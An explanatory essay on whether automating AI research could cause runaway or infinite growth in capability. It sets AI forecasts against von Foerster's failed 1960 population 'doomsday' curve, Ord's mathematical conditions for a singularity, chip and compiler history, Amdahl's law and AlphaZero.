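Cunningham and colleagues describe a harsher limit as an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. Capability would rise with each advance, hit a ceiling and stay there until the company acquired more chips. The evidence they cite shows that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but it does not establish such a hard ceiling. Physical limits on computing must eventually push r below 1, as Chan and colleagues accept, but no one knows how capable AI systems would be by then.

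The other half of the calculation is an upper limit on the gains. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could set one for how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse, but there is no accepted limit on how much more research a smarter AI system could do. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to predict an AI's growth as exactly as Fermi predicted the effect of pulling the rod out another twelve inches, though he hoped that researchers could settle the rougher question of whether that growth would become self-sustaining at all.

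The companies could obtain some of the missing numbers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its research teams and compare the results, though this would be expensive. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little without more computers, adding large numbers of artificial researchers would probably face the same limit.

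## The singularity: when a growth curve appears to reach infinity

If r stays above 1 in the growth equation for AI research, each doubling of software quality takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into a limited period. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues calculate that this period is 19 months with the averages Chan and colleagues use. At the end of it, software quality in the equation becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, and Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models expects real progress to reach it.

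Mathematicians call the date at which a growth curve reaches infinity a finite-time singularity. People who write about the future of technology use "singularity" more loosely, often for something that doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and early electronic computers and had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept changing faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue, though he gave no equation or date for it.

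In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge attributed the singularity to machines that design better machines, essentially the same cause Good had proposed. Vinge expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because the old ways of understanding the world would stop working there, so nobody living before it could say much about life afterwards.

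The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted a singularity in 2045. He meant a period when technology changes so quickly that it permanently transforms human life, not a point at which anything becomes infinite. Ord notes that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred a growth law that never reaches infinity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

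These meanings need different evidence. Software that became ten times better every year forever would fit Kurzweil's description and probably Vinge's, but its growth curve would never reach infinity. Vinge's meaning is the hardest to test because it depends as much on the forecaster as on the event. Nobody in 1700 could have described life in 1900, yet no growth curve reached infinity between those dates. Only the mathematical meaning allows a date to be calculated from data, and scientists have tried this at least once for a process that everyone could then watch.

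### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

They started from the usual equation for a population, dN/dt = a × N, where N is the number of individuals and a is births minus deaths per individual per year. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, biologists let a fall as N rises, because the flies compete for food, and the population then levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for humans. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with hunger and disease, and a might rise with N. This gives

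dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1+1/k)

with the solution

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and a₀, K, k and t₀ are constants. As t approaches t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues called t₀ "doomsday".

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to 24 population estimates, from the year 0 to 1958. The best values were 2026.87 for t₀ (give or take 5.5 years), 0.990 for k and 179 billion for K, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Because k is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀, and it doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. (They printed this fraction as 0.445, but their equation gives 0.50.) The curve implied a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news!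 The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

Von Foerster and colleagues defended the forecast by noting that it extended only 4% further in time than their data. But their curve was a hyperbola, on which a short step in time can be an enormous step in population. Their data covered about five doublings in nearly 2,000 years, and the curve required another six by the end of 2025, followed by infinitely many in the eleven months before it reached infinity.

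The curve also fails far enough back in time. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, before the universe existed. For the year 0 it gives about 95 million people, but historians now usually estimate 170 million or more, so part of the good fit came from the estimates available in 1960.

### Why population followed the curve

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for this kind of growth. He found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, and he derived this pattern from two assumptions.

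Kremer's first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote about population around 1800. When farming improves, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology produces more people but hardly any lasting gain in wealth. Kremer's other assumption was that each person has about the same chance of a useful idea and that everyone can copy it. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves. Together, these assumptions make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to population, or dN/dt = c × N², where c is a constant. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

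Kremer also looked at a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Europe, Asia and Africa, and for roughly ten thousand years each region had to rely mainly on its own ideas. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that could support the most people should have advanced furthest. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. However, the sample is only four regions, and they differed in many ways besides size.

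Of the common comparisons for AI self-acceleration, human population growth has the most similar feedback loop, because each part has a counterpart. People produced ideas, ideas produced food, and food produced more people, much as AI systems could write software that lets a company run more AI systems. Population followed this loop for a very long time, so accelerating loops can occur in the real world. But each cycle took centuries, and people could break the loop by having fewer children even when they had more food.

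### Why it stopped

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

For three decades the forecast looked too cautious, and Umpleby titled a 1987 follow-up *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But the population growth rate had already peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the forecast, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026).

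The population took some thirty years to fall behind the curve after its growth rate stopped rising, because it first built up a lead. In the 1960s it was growing by about 2% a year, while staying on the curve required only about 1.5%. The required rate did not reach 2% until 1977. By 1994 it was 3%, the actual rate had dropped to about 1.5%, and the lead was gone. AI capabilities could likewise stay on an accelerating curve for some time after the loop has weakened, so the growth rate is the better early indicator.

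The growth rate fell because the second half of Kremer's loop failed. As people became richer and more of their children survived, they had smaller families, and new ideas raised incomes far more than population. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth decline at high incomes.

When the date arrived, most commentators treated it as a curiosity. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Cohen, who explained that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. Cohen criticised von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

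This is fairer to the curve than to the article, which von Foerster and colleagues ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Some governments did impose limits, China above all, but in most countries families had fewer children without being compelled. The population is still growing, and the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084, according to GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026).

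Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the article with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should act on population growth before finite resources limited it. He also concludes that past data are a poor guide to a system that can regulate itself. Critics of intelligence-explosion models could make the same point about AI companies and governments, which can also respond to what they see. But the population response came from billions of separate decisions over decades, and a few companies working on a timescale of months would have to respond far more quickly and deliberately.

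A failed date does not permanently refute the equation either. In the interactive version in *End of the world in 2026?*, moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising k to 1.17 still gives a reasonable fit. A hyperbola with adjustable constants can nearly always be refitted with a later date for infinity, so the better test is whether the cause of the acceleration is still operating.

### What a curve needs to reach infinity

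UA.News describes the 1960 curve as exponential, a common mistake. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year and never reaches infinity. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called super-exponential, and it reaches infinity in some cases but not others. Ord's main result concerns the difference between these cases.

Suppose A grows at a rate f(A), so dA/dt = f(A). The time A takes to grow by a small amount dA is then dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the time until the singularity, if the total is finite. Ord calls this requirement of a finite total the blow-up condition. If f(A) = A², as in Kremer's model, the total is finite. If f(A) = A, which is exponential growth, the total is infinite, so A never reaches infinity.

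The function f(A) = A × log(A) lies between the two. Its percentage growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential, but A still takes infinite time to reach infinity. Log(A) itself grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially, the kind of growth Kurzweil favoured. Ord suggests how AI research might follow such a law. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log(A), the result is A × log(A). He concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, since squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity.

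The range widens a great deal once a model includes generation time, which the equations above leave out. Ord therefore counts rounds of the feedback loop. Round n takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to A. He proves that A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two things hold:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

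A finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can only produce a finite A. For A to reach infinity by a given date, infinitely many rounds must therefore finish before that date, which is possible only if their durations have a finite sum. The gains must also have an infinite sum, because otherwise A would never exceed a fixed limit, however many rounds there were.

A singularity requires both that the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and that A grows without limit over them. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is infinite, because that series grows without limit, although very slowly. No singularity can then occur, even if each round multiplies A by an enormous and growing number. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and A will reach infinity even if the gains shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. How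 quickly the rounds get shorter therefore matters more to a singularity than the size of each improvement, which gets most of the attention in arguments about AI.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple example in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling would also make them think twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on, so an infinite number of doublings would take a total of 4 years.

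Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time without an exponential speed-up. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, but a speed-up in proportion to n is too slow. Both versions leave out the rising labour and capital that faster chips have required, and the physical limits on chips.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The figure is illustrative, but some training runs already take that long. The first four doublings take as long as before, and then the two curves separate.

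| Years since the start | Speed, rounds shrinking for ever | Speed, no round under three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

From the fourth doubling on, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth by a factor of 16 a year. Until then, an observer could not have told the two processes apart.

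The floor prevents infinite growth, but growth may still be extreme. Chan and colleagues mention ways to avoid long training runs, such as improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, or making training more efficient so that a given ability requires less of it. If these reduced the floor to a week, the example would give 52 doublings a year, which is growth by a factor of several thousand trillion. Some other limit, such as the supply of electricity or new ideas, would surely stop the process first. Ord also notes that the danger does not depend on the shape of the curve. If automation only made AI progress ten times as fast as it would be with people alone, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

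He expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and it eventually levels off as A nears a ceiling. That ceiling could lie well below the limits of intelligence itself. Training data might lack certain kinds of knowledge, or the approach behind the first AI systems might stop yielding improvements, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

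The middle phase is the only super-exponential one, and it would look like the beginning of a singularity. A measure of AI ability whose growth rate rises steadily by 10 percentage points a month never reaches infinity, but many people would see a hyperbola if it grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how the process behaves all the way up.

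### Fixed delays and diverted researchers

Solomonoff's example assumes that each round brings exactly one doubling, but in the growth equation for AI research, the gains get larger from round to round if r is above 1. Li and colleagues, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists, added a fixed delay to that equation. In their version, an improvement starts to help with research only after a time D, but the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the latest software.

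They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity in this model, whatever the value of r. Growth is still faster than in the floored example. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r over each period D. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' averages, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, which is doubly exponential growth of the kind Kurzweil had in mind. Software that had already improved 16-fold would be 256 times as good as at the start after about six months, and about 65,000 times as good after a year.

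The result holds only if all of the feedback is delayed. Li and colleagues caution that it does not cover a system with a second, instant channel. AI research may have something close to one, because a model can rewrite scaffolds in seconds. Such a channel would be analogous to the prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile.

Li and colleagues also examine a change more like the one that ended hyperbolic population growth, in which the gains go to something other than more growth. If a company moves a constant share of its artificial researchers to other work, such as safety, growth still reaches infinity, only later. Moving half of them permanently would make the wait about 2.6 times as long. The singularity disappears only if the share keeps rising as the software improves. At the same average values, just slowing growth to an exponential would require the company to divert 47% of the workforce when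 the software was ten times as good as at the start, and 85% when it was a thousand times as good. Families made a similar shift as incomes rose, but an AI company racing its rivals has strong reasons not to.

### Infinities that come from the measure

A curve can also reach infinity because of the unit someone chose. Suppose an AI system fails at 20% of its tasks, and its failure rate drops steadily by one percentage point a month. An engineer who records the average number of tasks per failure will get 5 at the start, 10 after ten months, 20 after fifteen and 100 after nineteen. After twenty months the number is infinite, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes on that set of tasks. These figures lie exactly on the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted, with k equal to 1.

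Ord warns that the best-known measure of general AI ability has a similar flaw. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has grown exponentially or a little faster. If it went to infinity, Ord argues, that would only mean the system could reliably do the kinds of task in METR's collection at any length. The system might still learn poorly from few examples or lack creativity, and another system might do much harder work with far less computing power. In practice the curve would stop sooner, because METR's tasks go up to about 16 hours of human work and METR says it cannot measure beyond that. A longer horizon also does not by itself shorten the rounds of the feedback loop, so its growth is weak evidence for the condition that matters most.

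Physicists have met the same problem. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates. No choice of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre.

Plotting the logarithm of A instead of A itself can change whether growth counts as super-exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity, because if A grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. This only partly protects conclusions about AI from the choice of measure, since some measures can go to infinity while others stay finite. Software efficiency, the usual A in models of automated AI research, may be one that does. Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not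 produce an AI system that excels at tasks without such answers.

### Could anyone see it coming?

Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential progress. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant if progress is steady and shrinks a little after each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer sees the exact date of every improvement and knows both the original pace and how much the waits would shrink under acceleration. The table gives the earliest point at which such an observer could decide with a 5% chance of error either way, again using the averages from Chan and colleagues.

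| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until the decision | Average months left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| a doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Many small steps give earlier warning than a few large ones, because small steps come often and each gives some information about the pace. When each improvement is as large as a doubling, the observer reaches a conclusion only once progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start.

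The times are illustrations, and real observers know less than the imaginary one. They don't know the underlying pace exactly, and Li and colleagues think that observers without this knowledge would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. Real observers also don't know when acceleration began. The public sees only occasional model releases and published papers, and someone who sees only a summary of the record can't do better than the imaginary observer. A company's own staff see many of the small steps, which is an argument for giving outside inspectors access to internal results. Inspectors could also learn things that the model leaves out, such as how much of the work still needs people.

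Even someone certain that progress was accelerating would struggle to name the date, because in this model the uncertainty about the remaining time is a constant fraction of that time. In an accidental parallel, von Foerster and colleagues claimed in 1960 that Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The margins shrank in years, but they were about a quarter, a quarter and a seventh of the time then left.

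Uncertainty about r matters more. Li and colleagues used a range of values that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09. This range gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the equation reaches infinity within about 17 months in half of the cases, but takes more than five years in 15% of them and more than ten years in 7%. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Reporting only an average or a most likely date hides most of this uncertainty.

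### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus used national statistics to examine whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. He argued that the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If replacing them is hard, computing becomes a smaller part of the economy's costs as it gets cheaper, and the scarce inputs hold growth back. If it is easy, machines gradually take over production, and growth depends increasingly on how quickly the machines improve.

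In that second case, the growth rate of the economy is roughly the share of output that people invest multiplied by the productivity of the machines. If productivity rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, and output grows doubly exponentially. Output therefore doesn't become infinite at any particular date, so Nordhaus's economic singularity fits Kurzweil's meaning better than the mathematician's.

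In an economy on this path, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow relative to output, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Nordhaus checked mainly American data and found that the hypothesis failed most of his tests. Productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income had risen, as predicted. But even the trends that fit the hypothesis implied that the crossing was on the order of a century away, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

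His data end before AI systems wrote most of the code at any company, so the result is only weak evidence about the period since. The result of one test has probably moved towards a singularity, because AI companies have been spending heavily on computers. But the investment condition is the easiest to meet, since investment shows only that people expect the machines to replace labour. Faster productivity growth would be much stronger evidence of a singularity.

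Such growth would also lag behind progress in the laboratories. Nordhaus's tests measure the economy as a whole, and an AI laboratory could shorten its research rounds from months to weeks without visibly affecting national output until other firms used the results. The tests could therefore show that an economic acceleration had begun, but a negative result in any given year would not show that the loop inside the laboratories was weak.

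## Computers and other tools that helped to build their successors

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for more than half a century, and programmers have used old programming languages to create new ones for almost as long. Both fields progressed quickly for decades, but without runaway acceleration. Anyone who expects automated AI research to cause it has to explain which part of the process is different.

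### Chips and compilers

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors (tiny switches), which its designers drew by hand. By 2013 the largest of Intel's Core i7 processors had over two billion, and Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers could no longer design such chips without computers. Engineers now describe what a circuit should do in a specialized programming language. Software turns the description into logic gates, places them, routes the wires and simulates the result, so engineers can find mistakes before a factory makes the chip. These programs run on the previous generation of chips, so each faster generation shortens the work on the next.

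AI systems have begun to help with the earlier stage of deciding what to build. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that systems based on language models produced publishable ideas for chip architecture 95% of the time, and that in 64% of cases they found valid alternatives the human authors had not considered. It calls an automated loop of invention and testing inevitable, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from designs that nobody has yet manufactured at scale. It also concludes that computer architecture is now short of problems rather than solutions, and people still choose most of the problems.

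Each round of the chip loop requires a factory to make the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that if AI did the work, new chip technology would take many months to reach AI companies. Factories would first have to adopt it and then make a stock of chips. Building more factories would take years.

Compilers can help to build their successors without a factory. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and it is often written in the same language that it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose programmers add a trick that makes every translated program run 20% faster. They first translate the new compiler with the old one, which produces a compiler that applies the trick but does not yet run faster itself. When this compiler translates its own source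 code, the result applies the trick and also runs 20% faster. A third pass produces exactly the same program as the second. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, routinely run all three passes and compare the last two to check for errors.

The loop stops there because making a compiler faster doesn't enable it to devise new optimizations. People have to do that, and they have done it slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that compiler research doubled the speed of programs about every 18 years, while better chips did so about every 18 months.

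### Diminishing returns in Moore's law

For decades the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip doubled about every two years, a regularity called Moore's law after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. Companies kept up this pace by hiring more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling at the same rate now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the paper, gives the fall in each researcher's productivity as 6.8% a year, so it halves about every ten years.

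Better design tools did not prevent this decline, but they may still have saved work every time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates the saving from the decline by comparing the least work an innovation needs with and without the products of earlier innovations. In an invented example, one generation of chips needs 150 person-years of work without the latest tools and 100 with them, and the next needs 400 without them and 200 with them. The tools now save half the work instead of a third, but the company needs twice as many person-years.

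*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites Bloom and colleagues' findings to argue against people who expect AI to accelerate research. It notes that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years. But falling productivity does not by itself rule out an accelerating loop. Whether the loop accelerates depends on r, which measures how much output grows with each doubling of research effort.

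Chips do well on this test. An 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and transistor density doubled about 21 times over the same forty-odd years. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, an r of about 5. Forethought gives the same ratio for computing power per dollar. This is far above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI research. The economy as a whole does much worse. If American productivity grows by about 1.5% a year while research productivity falls by about 5%, r is only about 0.3. Bloom and colleagues' work is therefore good evidence against an explosion driven by research in general, but not against one driven by chips.

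Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own design left out the fact that research gets harder. Adding the difficulty that Bloom and colleagues found for chips changes the result only a little. With r at 5 (λ = 1 and β = 0.2), each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of half as long, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in 4.7 years instead of 4. Diminishing returns in chip research were therefore too weak to prevent an explosion. No explosion happened because doubling the speed of chips did not double the number of chip researchers.

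Yudkowsky had put a similar point to Kurzweil, who suggested in an impromptu reply that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers became more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought this would require a strange coincidence, because a problem on which human engineers had made steady progress would have to become much harder just when AI systems took over. He asked his readers to imagine minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and doubted that they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

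But they might spend most of that time waiting for a factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that physical experiments would increasingly hold back research if only the thinking became easier. It also conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort over one year would be equivalent to only about a 30-fold speed-up, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.74. Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel could have doubled its research staff, with difficulty, but had not. He took this to mean that many discoveries in the field have to come one after another.

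The r of 5 is also probably too high for a loop that runs on labour alone. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as staff. The estimate also depends on how output is measured, because a chip with twice as many transistors is rarely twice as useful. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to keep to the schedule the industry expected, in which case the steady pace was partly a business decision.

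Not everyone accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three objections: that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, and that new technology has become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says artificial researchers might add enough effort to far outweigh the growing difficulty. It leaves open whether this difficulty is already slowing AI research.

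### The work that people still do

The other reason why these loops stayed steady is that the tools did only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks and software takes over tasks that used to fill 80 of them. If the software does those tasks instantly, the remaining 20 weeks of human work still have to happen, and the project goes 5 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general formula

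speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that the software does and s is how many times faster than people it does it. The table shows the speed-up for the whole project.

| Speed of the software compared with people | Software does 80% of the work | Software does 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 50 |
| instant | 5 | 100 |

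In the middle column, speeding up the software from 10 to 100 times human speed shortens the project by only about a quarter. Each new generation of tools then helps less than the one before, even if the tools keep improving at the same rate, so the feedback gradually weakens.

The software engineer Fred Brooks applied the same reasoning to programming in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He distinguished the essential difficulty of programming, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing those decisions in a form that a computer can use. Programming languages and compilers reduce the accidental difficulty. Brooks argued that removing all of it could make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He doubted that it did, because earlier languages had already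 dealt with the worst of it.

Chan and colleagues reply to such precedents that AI systems could do far more of the work on their successors. The formula supports this reply, because the limit depends heavily on p. Raising the software's share from 80% to 90% doubles the maximum speed-up from 5 to 10, and raising it to 95% doubles it again. If AI systems did everything, human work would impose no limit. AI systems can also do part of the work that Brooks called essential, since they now propose designs as well as write code.

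Full automation would also let AI companies expand their research workforce without hiring people. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law took about four decades of hiring. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge an AI company's artificial workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

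The current value of p is harder to know. AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, but writing code is only one part of research. If writing code had taken 30% of the staff's time, doing 80% of it instantly would save 24% of the total and make the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher, because AI systems also help with experiments and analysis, or lower, because people spend time checking the code.

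Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others in which hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent an explosion if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. There is almost no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow everything else.

### A new loop or a better programming tool

Toner and colleagues found that several different models of how automation proceeds underlie the dispute over whether AI research tools are a new kind of feedback loop or just better programming tools.

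In the most dramatic model, AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times as productive. By Amdahl's formula, AI would have to do at least 17%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the work to reach these levels. Researchers who expect this believe that faster progress would soon remove each bottleneck. In a second model, automation rises in the same way, but the extra research yields so little that capabilities level off early.

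In a third model, some tasks, such as devising new research programmes or running data centres, are hard to automate and limit the speed of progress. In a fourth, researchers repeatedly discover that further progress needs new kinds of human work, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

The history of programming fits the fourth model best. When compilers took over the translation into machine code, programmers wrote larger programs and spent their time on problems that small programs had never raised. Chip designers likewise used faster tools to design far more complicated chips, rather than to produce the old designs in a few weeks. Toner and colleagues propose watching for the same pattern in AI laboratories. The comparison with programming tools will look stronger if AI takes over tasks and the staff keep finding new ones that it cannot do, and weaker if a laboratory's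 output grows while its researchers run out of things to do.

Each side can explain away much of the evidence in the meantime. In 2025 AI models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others blamed poor software and expected quick improvement. People who expect a plateau are also less impressed by a rising share of automated tasks, because the tasks automated first may have been the easiest to describe and check.

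The boundary between a tool and a self-improving system is also vague. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One objection to banning self-improvement was that a wide definition would cover even a compiler optimisation. One participant thought self-improvement would come much more gradually than people imagine, with no day when somebody suddenly gets it working. Another thought a model would cross a threshold once it could judge and rank its own answers, after which human time, a major constraint on research, would no longer hold it back.

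### Programs that taught themselves games

Game-playing programs reached that point years ago, because the rules of a game determine who has won. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. By DeepMind's measurements, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

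Its learning method is a feedback loop. A neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the suggestions to look ahead, so it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays many games against itself this way, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the result of each game. The improved network then helps the search find even better moves in the next round. This process uses no human games.

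AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply and then levelled off before training ended. The size of its network was fixed, and no amount of practice could take it beyond perfect play. More importantly, skill at chess did not help AlphaZero design a better learning method, which was the work of DeepMind's researchers. Skill at AI research would help with designing the next learning method, so the comparison with games leaves out the most important connection in Good's argument.

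Games show how fast progress can be when scoring is automatic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimates that training efficiency doubled about every four months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, compared with 16 months for image recognition. The estimates for games are rougher and cover shorter periods, and human researchers made these gains. Progress in one well-scored field is also a poor guide to progress in others. The same survey found that, over several decades, nearly half of all families of computer algorithms saw almost no improvement on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

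AI research lies somewhere between chess, where each game has a clear result, and a laboratory science. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can test a change and see whether it speeds up their own development, whereas biology may have to rely on slower and noisier experiments. But many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected having good ideas to be harder to automate than carrying out research. Two thought that AI could easily generate ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. One doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and experts with decades of experience often cannot recognise those few in advance.

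### The evolution of the human brain

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. It did not build its own successor, because a smarter ape cannot redesign its descendants' genes. Yudkowsky uses evolution to estimate how quickly intelligence improves when the force improving it stays roughly constant, and then asks what would happen if that force grew with the intelligence.

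Yudkowsky finds no sign that each step in the evolution of human brains became much harder than the last. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and in the fossil record their growth over the past few million years looks steady or slightly accelerating. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if evolution had found more efficient brain designs and extra thinking had been of little use, brains could have shrunk to save energy. Because they grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable, which suggests that improvements in software and hardware can reinforce each other.

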